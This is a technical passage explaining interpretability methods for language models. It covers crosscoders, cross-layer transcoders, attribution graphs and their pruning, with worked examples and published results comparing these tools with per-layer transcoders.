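A short chain in an attribution graph may represent a longer computation. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, so "Dallas, Texas, Austin" is a sequence of concepts, each of which can include features from several layers. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, also lets one feature write to many later layers at once, which can remove intermediate steps from the graph. The graph may also show steps the model doesn't take, since they warn that an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the model. The swap from Texas to California is stronger evidence than the graph because it changed the model's answer.

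These examples are also a selected group. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The chains described here have two or three conceptual steps, while the models have dozens of layers. Each step may take many layers, or the models may have longer chains that are harder to find. None of these experiments sets an upper limit on the number of steps.

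### Which layers share representations

If one conceptual step takes many layers, it is useful to know which layers represent concepts in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues computed the similarity between every pair of word directions at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared these similarity patterns between layers. The layers fell into three blocks. The lens showed little meaningful content in roughly the first third of the network. A long middle block, from about 38 to 92% of the depth, contained abstract concepts that persisted across nearby tokens. In the last block, the directions mainly reflected the next token.

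The boundaries may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers and some models changed more gradually. An experiment that did not rely on the lens supports the first boundary. The researchers fed the model a blend of the embeddings of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers the stream reflected the blend roughly in proportion, but from about 38% of the depth it switched sharply to one country or the other.

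The middle block is a natural place to look for features that several layers share, but this comparison doesn't show that a concept keeps the same direction throughout the block. If a layer applied the same rotation to every word direction, the similarities between words would not change, so it would still match the layer before it perfectly. The word directions also account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream, so most of what the layers represent could follow a different pattern.

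## Crosscoders: one set of features for many layers

A *crosscoder* learns one set of features for many layers, as a multi-layer SAE does, but gives each feature a separate direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method partly to find features in cross-layer superposition.

### How a crosscoder works

Let x_l be the residual stream after layer l at one token position. A crosscoder multiplies each x_l by an encoder matrix for that layer, adds up the results, and applies a ReLU:

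z = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l x_l + b_enc)

This gives a single list of feature strengths, z, for all the layers together. A separate decoder for each layer then rebuilds that layer's vector from z:

x̂_l = W_dec^l z + b_dec^l

Feature i therefore has one strength per token, but a different decoder vector d_i^l at every layer. Training minimizes

Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error at every layer. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength and to the summed lengths of its decoder vectors.

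Suppose a crosscoder for two layers has a feature with a bias of −0.1. If layer 1 contributes 0.7 to the feature's input on some token and layer 2 contributes 0.4, the feature's strength is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1. If its decoder vectors are (2, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 3) for layer 2, it adds each vector to the reconstruction of that layer. These directions are perpendicular, so a researcher comparing separate SAEs for the two layers by cosine similarity would find no match. The crosscoder represents them as one feature because they occur on the same tokens.

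The penalty for this feature is (2 + 3)λ, or 5λ. Treating the two vectors as one long vector would give a length of √(2² + 3²), and so a penalty of about 3.6λ. Two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 5λ under either rule, so merging them lowers the penalty under the joint length but not under the sum. The sum also makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues trained crosscoders on two models at once and report that the sum encourages features specific to one model, while the joint length does not. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, so it may suit researchers who don't need layer-specific features.

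Even with the sum, a small dictionary favors features that are useful in many places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a feature shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both, so its net benefit doubles. A model-specific feature has to be active more often to be worth including, and it may respond to unrelated things. In real models, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In synthetic data, this gap appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to learn 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 to learn 450. The experiments compared only models, but the same reasoning should apply to layers, so features that appear in only a few layers of a deep network would be at a disadvantage.

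### Causal and acausal forms

The basic crosscoder is *acausal*, meaning that its features can read from and write to any layer. A feature may use layer 40 to help rebuild layer 10, although no information in the model flows in that direction. This is acceptable for cataloguing features, but not for tracing which ones cause others.

In the *weakly causal* crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues built, each feature reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and all later ones. A *strictly causal* crosscoder predicts only what the model computes after the point where the feature reads. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder does not capture what attention computes, so researchers must handle attention separately.

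Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the advantage for tracing with a hypothetical circuit. Suppose features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer 10, the MLPs in layers 12 and 13 combine them into feature 3, and all three remain through layer 14. Separate SAEs for layers 10 to 14 would learn features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 features. A graph of their effects would have ten arrows connecting features to their own copies in the next layer, and four showing features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 in two stages. With an ideal crosscoder, the graph would have three features and two arrows. If all three features lasted another 50 layers, the SAEs would need 150 more features, while the crosscoder would need no more.

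A causal crosscoder also lets researchers trace a feature's cause in fewer steps. If a feature that reads layer 10 depends on one that reads layer 1 and writes to every later layer, a researcher can go straight back to layer 1 without passing through the copies in between. However, Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's actual computation. In the example, the two arrows would look the same whether layers 12 and 13 compute feature 3 jointly or layer 13 amplifies what layer 12 wrote.

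### Results on an 18-layer model

To test how much structure layers share, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalized the activity at each layer so that all layers counted about equally.

For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. It could represent a persistent concept once and use the remaining features for other concepts. But a crosscoder with F features takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with F features each. With large amounts of training computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

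That loss penalizes a feature separately at every layer. If the aim is to describe the whole model with as few active features as possible, the crosscoder's L0 should be compared with the sum of the 18 SAEs' L0s. By this measure, the crosscoder used far fewer active features for a given reconstruction error. Clustering similar SAE features after training might achieve the same in theory, but differences between SAE training runs make that difficult.

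The researchers hoped to reduce the computation needed by limiting each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers. A window of 1 amounts to separate SAEs, and a window of 18 is the full crosscoder. The loss changed fairly steadily between these extremes, so no window size gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the computation. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same amount of computation.

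The weakly causal version was slightly more efficient to train than the full crosscoder but slightly less efficient than separate SAEs. For a given dictionary size, it performed worse than the full crosscoder by a factor of three to four. Lindsey and colleagues think that faster code for sparse decoders could make it more efficient than separate SAEs.

They also looked at where features appear by plotting the lengths of the decoder vectors of 50 random features across layers. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and fell on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers. The researchers informally judged crosscoder features to be about as interpretable as SAE features.

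In another preliminary experiment, they trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three models tended to share features, as did the late layers. But the middle layers of the smallest model had a different group of features from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models do more than spread the same representations over more layers, though the researchers had not yet examined the features behind the difference.

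### Why feature directions drift

A crosscoder feature has a decoder vector at every layer, so researchers can compare those vectors to measure how much the feature's direction changes between layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still changed substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction in every layer where they were strong, while others lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

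Studies without crosscoders have also found drift. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) defines a concept's direction as the difference between the model's average activity on texts with and without the concept. Over the layers where a concept takes shape, the cosine similarity between its first and last directions averaged only 0.285. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that *steering directions*, the vectors researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, rotate in models with 28 to 34 layers. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, was more stable and kept a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

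A feature that stayed in the residual stream unmodified would not change direction, so later layers must be adding something, though they don't have to erase the original. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) after layer 10, and layer 11 adds (0, 1) whenever that feature is active. The best decoder vector after layer 11 is then (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the old direction even though the original (1, 0) component is unchanged.

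Lindsey and colleagues looked for the source of such additions with a crosscoder trained around a single MLP. Its encoder took only the residual stream before the MLP as input, while its decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors revealed three clear groups of features: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both.

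The MLP presumably computed the features found only in its output. These features were often more abstract than their strongest inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of that kind in particular contexts.

The features found both before and after the MLP help explain drift. Their directions in the two places were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly weak and varied widely between features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggested that MLPs move features to new directions. If many layers do this, a feature's direction in the stream will gradually change. The experiment did not test whether removing the MLPs' contributions would stop the drift.

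### Measuring how many layers a feature uses

Long decoder vectors at many layers seem to show that a crosscoder has found a feature shared by those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that this can be misleading, because the decoders show only where a feature writes and not which layers determine when it is active. They compare two scores. *Norm coherence* uses the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors:

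Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖ / max_l ‖d_i^l‖

*Functional coherence* uses the layers that the feature depends on. The researchers set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, leave the others intact, and measure how much the feature's strength changes:

S_i^l = E[ |z_i(x) − z_i(x without layer l)| / z_i(x) ]

They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The score is then

Σ_l S_i^l / max_l S_i^l

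Norm coherence and functional coherence both range from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally. Suppose a feature in a four-layer crosscoder has decoder vectors of equal length, so its norm coherence is 4. If removing layer 2 changes the feature's strength by 90% and removing any one of the other three layers changes it by 3%, its functional coherence is (0.90 + 3 × 0.03)/0.90, or 1.1.

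Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight consecutive middle layers of four models. In Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's features averaged above 7 in norm coherence but only about 2 in functional coherence. Most features therefore depended mainly on one or two layers while writing to all eight.

Features with high and low functional coherence also tended to differ in content. These examples come from an improved crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B:

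| Feature | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbs of advocacy | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Negative words, such as "regret" | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing braces | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Functional coherence alone is not enough to support Demou and colleagues' conclusion that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. If a feature persists in the residual stream, an encoder can detect it from a single layer, and the decoders can rebuild it at all the others. A weakly causal crosscoder does this, and its functional coherence is 1 by design. The score measures how the crosscoder detects a feature, not how many layers of the model helped compute it. It does show that long decoder vectors at many layers are not evidence that the crosscoder combined information from those layers.

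Other crosscoders may not have such high norm coherence either. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side. Demou and colleagues covered a shorter stretch of layers and limited how many features could be active instead of penalizing decoder length. Either difference could make their decoder vectors more even in length.

### Factorized and masked crosscoders

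Demou and colleagues attribute low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. Each feature has separate, unlinked weights at different layers, and the loss does not discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (*fmxcoder*) changes both properties.

The factorization builds every encoder weight from three small matrices:

E_(j,i,l) = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

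Here j is a dimension of the stream, i is a feature, l is a layer, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form with its own matrices. Since B_i appears in feature i's weights at every layer, a training update that improves the feature at one layer also changes it at the others. The researchers chose matrix sizes that gave the same total number of parameters as a standard crosscoder.

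Masking sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, separately for each token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads only one layer disappears whenever that layer is masked, which raises the reconstruction error. Training therefore favors features that read from several layers.

These changes cut the mean squared reconstruction error by 25 to 50% compared with the standard crosscoder. The researchers also tested how well single features could identify categories, such as the topic of a news story or the language of a text, in six classification tasks. The table shows average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

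| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized only | Factorized and masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The full fmxcoders also had 3 to 13 times as many features with a clear shared meaning as the standard crosscoders, according to GPT-4o-mini, which judged features by the tokens that activated them most. In Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319.

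In Pythia-410M, neither factorization nor masking raised functional coherence much by itself, but together they roughly doubled it. Factorization accounts for the better classification scores, and adding masking lowered them by 5 to 9 points. Raising the masking rate to 10% brought functional coherence to about 4 but reduced classification scores by up to 14 points. So a crosscoder whose features depend on more layers is not necessarily more useful. The higher functional coherence is also partly to be expected, since masking trains the crosscoder to cope with the same kind of removal that metric measures.

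The evidence covers only eight middle layers, with one training run for each version. Demou and colleagues say that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at telling shared meaning from surface patterns. They did not test whether an fmxcoder makes a computation easier to trace.

A broader comparison is more favorable to standard crosscoders. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) computed the virtual weights between each feature at one layer and all features at the next, in eight models, and measured the five strongest connections' share of the total absolute weight. The share was 33 to 39% for crosscoders, compared with 20 to 24% for ordinary SAEs and 32 to 36% for cross-layer transcoders. Their own method, which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next, scored higher, but they acknowledge that the measure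 overlaps with the method's training objective. More concentrated connections are easier to follow, although virtual weights alone can't show which connections matter on real text.

### Interactions between features

A crosscoder lists the features present at each layer but does not explain how they combine to produce new ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of what is missing by considering how one could use a crosscoder to prove that a model performs well. Running the model on every example would prove this, but it would be the longest possible proof. On this view, a good explanation of the model should allow a shorter one.

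The proof works layer by layer. If the crosscoder's reconstruction is off by at most ε_(l−1) after one layer, then after the next it is off by at most

ε_l = K_l ε_(l−1) + t_l

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. The term t_l is the gap between the layer's output on the reconstructed input and the output the crosscoder predicts. Part of this gap comes from interactions between features, because the crosscoder adds up their contributions, whereas an MLP neuron applies a ReLU to their combined input.

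To estimate this part, the researchers find the *dominant* feature for each neuron and token, which is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. They count every other active feature as interacting with it. For neuron k, the interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j is

I(i, j) = (‖o_k‖ / N) · |z_j (v_k · d_j)|

where v_k is the neuron's input vector, o_k is its output vector, d_j is the decoder vector of feature j just before the MLP, and N adjusts for the scale of the layer.

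This measure is a conservative overestimate of how much features interact. Suppose the neuron has no bias, the dominant feature contributes 2, and another contributes 1. Then ReLU(2 + 1) equals ReLU(2) + ReLU(1), so the features do not interact. If the other feature contributes −1 instead, ReLU(2 − 1) is 1 while ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) is 2, so they do interact. The measure gives the same value in both cases. In ablation tests, though, it broadly agreed with Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which isolate what features contribute jointly but take far more computation.

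The main experiments used a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron's input. Adding a training penalty on the contributions of all other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased the error by 25%. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size.

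They also tested whether the dominant features were enough to preserve the model's performance. In the second layer, they kept only one feature per neuron on each token. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. With a penalty five times as strong, the features remained about as easy for GPT-4o to describe, but the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the model's performance as it did without a penalty. The result shows that researchers can choose features that make the model's MLPs easier to approximate with one feature per neuron. It does not show that the model itself uses one feature per neuron, because the penalty changes only the crosscoder.

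The measure also captures relationships that cosine similarity misses. Feature pairs with high cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates, but strongly interacting pairs could have different meanings, as when one feature represents an adjective and the other represents the context in which it appears. The researchers used interaction strengths to sort 1,536 features into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of some features in a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, versus 20% by chance. The clusters could suggest where to look for circuits, though the researchers did not trace any.

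The explicit formula covers only MLPs, and a complete proof would also have to account for attention and layer normalization. The error terms are still too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole model, even one with four layers.

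## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained *cross-layer transcoders* (CLTs), the main example of a strictly causal crosscoder, on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the CLTs to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace one output on one prompt back through the features that led to it.

### Training

Let x_l be the stream just before the MLP in layer l, at one token position, and let m_l be that MLP's output. The encoder for layer l computes the strengths of that layer's features:

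z_l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x_l)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0, while 0.6 stays 0.6.

To predict the MLP output at layer l, the CLT adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

m̂_l = Σ_(k≤l) W_dec^(k→l) z_k

In a model with 20 layers, a cross-layer transcoder feature that reads at layer 3 has 18 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), it would have only one.

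Training minimizes

Σ_l ‖m̂_l − m_l‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · z_i)

where d_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The second term differs from the crosscoder penalty in two ways. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. It also uses the joint length of the decoder vectors instead of the sum of their lengths, which makes it cheap for one feature to write to many layers.

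The largest CLTs had these results:

| Model | Features | Normalized reconstruction error | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The feature counts cover all layers together. The researchers started from dictionaries of 300,000 features, and reconstruction improved as the dictionaries grew.

### Replacement models

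The *replacement model* is the original network with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Attention runs as usual. The CLT's errors alter the residual stream that later layers receive. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. Then they fix all attention shares and normalization denominators at their recorded values, and add the missing part of each MLP output,

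r_l = m_l − m̂_l

as a constant. Now every MLP output, and so the final prediction, matches the original exactly.

This match holds for any CLT, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT that predicted zero everywhere would still give an exact match, with r_l equal to m_l, but its features would explain nothing. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Measuring how well the two models agree after a change to their activity requires interventions.

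### The weight of an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for active features, token embeddings, errors and likely next tokens. A feature active at three token positions has three nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. The open-source implementation *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

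The edge weights follow from writing out what a feature reads. Take a target feature t with encoder vector e_t, and consider a single token position without attention or normalization. The stream at that point is the embedding h_0 plus all earlier MLP outputs. In the local replacement model, each of those outputs is

m_k = Σ_s z_s d_s^k + r_k

where z_s is the strength of source feature s and d_s^k is the vector it writes at layer k. The *pre-activation* of t, its input before the JumpReLU, is the dot product of e_t with the stream:

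e_t · h_0 + Σ_s z_s Σ_k (d_s^k · e_t) + Σ_k (r_k · e_t)

For each source feature s, k runs from the layer where s reads to the last layer before t reads. Each term in this sum belongs to one node and is the weight of the edge from that node to t. The weights of the incoming edges therefore add up to t's pre-activation.

For example, suppose s reads at layer 3 with strength 2, and t reads at layer 5 with e_t = (1, 2). If s writes (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.5, 1) at layer 4, the two dot products with e_t are 1 and 2.5. Their sum, 3.5, is the virtual weight, and the edge weight is 2 × 3.5 = 7. Anything s writes at layer 5 or later comes too late to affect t. If the embedding contributes −1 and the errors contribute 0.5, the pre-activation is 6.5.

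Attention adds more routes but doesn't change the argument. Once the attention shares are fixed, each head is a linear map, so the edge weight becomes

A_(s→t) = z_s Σ_k (d_s^k)ᵀ J_k e_t

where J_k adds up all linear routes from the place where s writes at layer k to the place where t reads, and includes the fixed normalization. If the residual stream is the only route and there is no normalization, J_k is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

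Hanna and colleagues point out that a single backward pass from a node t gives the weights of all its incoming edges. This is faster than ablating features one at a time and more accurate than attribution patching. The computation needed for a whole graph grows with the number of active features. To save time, researchers can start at the output and trace back only from the nodes that influence it most.

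The edges are exact only for the local replacement model at its recorded activity. Each feature still has a threshold below which it outputs zero. If the threshold of t in the example is 4, halving s lowers t's pre-activation from 6.5 to 3, so t switches off instead of falling to 3. Its contributions to later features also disappear.

### Indirect influence and pruning

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers need to find the ones that matter to the output. For example, a graph might have a token embedding E, an error node R, a feature F and an output Y.

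| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E → F | 3 | 0.75 |
| R → F | −1 | 0.25 |
| F → Y | 4 | 0.8 |
| E → Y | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column takes the absolute value of each weight and divides it by the total for its target. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, so the path from E through F to Y has strength 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The entries of A² add up the strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is the *indirect influence* matrix:

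B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Every edge points forward through the network, so the series stops after the longest path.

In this graph, F has an influence of 0.8 on Y. E also has an influence of 0.8, with 0.2 direct and 0.6 through F. R has an influence of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. R works against Y by lowering F, but influence is calculated from absolute values, so it measures how much a node matters without showing whether the node promotes or suppresses the output. When there are several possible next tokens, researchers average a node's influence across them, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

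Ameisen and colleagues use influence to define two scores for a graph. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes through paths from tokens rather than errors. Here it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence. F gets 75% of its input from E, and Y gets all of its input from F and E. With weights of 0.8 for F and 1 for Y, completeness is (0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / 1.8, or 0.89. A well-explained step raises completeness even if an error enters further back, whereas the replacement score counts only paths that reach back to the tokens.

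Researchers use the same numbers to prune the graph. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. In the example, the edge from F to Y scores 0.8, the one from E to F scores 0.6, and the other two score 0.2 each. A much stricter edge threshold of 75% would keep only the path from E through F to Y.

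Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The table shows how different node thresholds changed the graph for an acronym prompt. Removed nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Long texts remain a problem for attribution graphs because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses SAE features that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. For ten turns with 250 tokens in total, this reduces the number of candidate nodes across four layers from about 128,000 to 5,000. Even so, the graph for a real 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges before pruning and about 110,000 after. Edge weights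 between turn-level features also predicted the effects of interventions less well than those between token-level features.

### Reading a graph

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. These letter features activate features for saying "DAG", which promote the answer. The word features also have direct edges to the answer, which pass through attention heads but no further MLP features.

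This description depends on how features are grouped. Three separate features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers combined them into one *supernode* because all three affect the same later features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked everywhere they needed it. A supernode can also suggest a single feature that the dictionary doesn't contain. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features of this kind tended to be less general in larger dictionaries.

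An attribution graph includes only active features by default, so it leaves out features whose inactivity matters. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about a familiar name would not show the suppressed features unless researchers already suspected they were relevant and added them.

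Addition shows successive steps more clearly. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel paths. One computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size with different degrees of precision. Between the inputs and the answer, *lookup table* features respond to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The paths then combine to give 95.

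Ameisen and colleagues prove that some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. Suppose a feature read both numbers directly and was active for every pair that adds up to 5. Its pre-activation would be g(a) + h(b), where g(a) is the first number's contribution and h(b) is the second's. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the pre-activations would have to exceed the threshold. But swapping the second numbers gives the same total:

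[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

So the feature would also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The same argument applies to the model's own neurons, at least when the two numbers contribute separately to their input. A general feature for a sum therefore needs at least one layer of features between it and the numbers.

Graphs for single prompts can't show whether the same connections are used elsewhere. For that, Ameisen and colleagues turned to the virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt. Among features active on addition problems, most of these weights made sense. Across the whole dictionary, many of the largest ones connected unrelated features, as we would expect from interference. The researchers therefore adjusted the virtual weight V_ij from feature i to feature j for how the two are active together:

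V_ij · E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

This removes connections between features that never occur together. It also hides strong suppression, because two features are seldom active together if one reliably switches the other off.

### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

Researchers can draw the same kind of graph with PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features in total for each. They give these figures for two example prompts:

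| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length is the average number of edges on the paths from a token to the output, weighted by path strength. In the small graph above, it is (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 1.75.

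The CLT and PLTs have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and path length can explain most of this difference. If every node gets a share c of its input from features and tokens and the rest from errors, completeness is c. The replacement score is then roughly c^n, the weight of n-step paths that avoid errors at every step. This gives 0.60 for the CLT (c = 0.80, n = 2.3) and 0.40 for the PLTs (c = 0.78, n = 3.7). Both are close to the reported scores, though the path lengths come from a different prompt and real errors are not spread so evenly. The CLT seems to explain each step about as well as the PLTs do, but its paths have fewer steps at which an error can enter.

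The researchers also scored graphs for 260 prompts from a public text collection. Switching from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the scores more than any other change they report, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains. A language model also rated CLT features as more interpretable than PLT features.

Comparing cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders with the same number of features favours CLTs, because each CLT feature has many decoder vectors and so more parameters. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using the same amount of training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

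### The Copenhagen chain

The Copenhagen prompt shows why CLT graphs have shorter paths. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven in which every feature is a Copenhagen feature that activates the next. The CLT graph replaces this chain with layer 1 features that write directly to all later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest why such amplification chains occur. In many models, including their 18-layer one, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Normalization divides by that norm, so a feature that the model writes only once has less and less effect on later layers. If the norm grew by 20% per layer, the feature would have only about 16% of its original effect after ten layers. To keep "Copenhagen" readable, the model has to strengthen it repeatedly.

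Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read and less vulnerable to missing features. If a dictionary had a 90% chance of containing each of seven required features, it would contain all seven only 48% of the time, and one missing feature is enough to stop a researcher from tracing the chain back to its source.

However, the PLT graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over successive layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange, because an early Copenhagen feature can supply the later Copenhagen and Denmark signals directly, even if the model produces each of them from the other.

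Suppressing Denmark in a middle layer should weaken Copenhagen in later layers if the two features really do strengthen each other, but leave it unchanged if an early Copenhagen feature produces all of the later Copenhagen signal. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT has a different causal structure from the model, and say that its graph is *mechanistically unfaithful* to the extent that the features also strengthen each other in the model. The PLT graph can't establish whether they do, because PLTs are approximations too.

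The replacement score measures how much influence comes from errors, so it also can't show whether the remaining paths are the ones the model uses. If a CLT skips a real step, there is one fewer place for an error to enter, so its score may rise even though it describes the model less accurately.

### Replications

In a 2025 report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They compared CLTs with PLTs on GPT-2 small using roughly the same number of parameters, so each PLT had 131,072 features and the CLT had 32,768 per layer. The CLT still had better replacement scores at the sparsity levels the researchers cared about, but they describe the PLTs as not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

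The gap between CLTs and PLTs was smaller in an image model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two preserved the model's accuracy about equally well when they replaced its MLPs. The paper favors CLTs because their decoders show what each layer's features contribute to later layers.

The Neuronpedia report also tests skip transcoders as a way to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute. A *skip transcoder* is a PLT with an extra linear map from input to output, which could in principle carry a feature forward to later layers. It reconstructed the MLP outputs better than an ordinary PLT but did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2, possibly because the linear map also carried earlier errors forward. It did improve the scores on Llama 3.2 1B, though less than a CLT did.

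Matching the model's predictions more closely did not help either. The contributors took transcoders trained to match each MLP separately and trained them further so that the whole replacement model would match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to optimize the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

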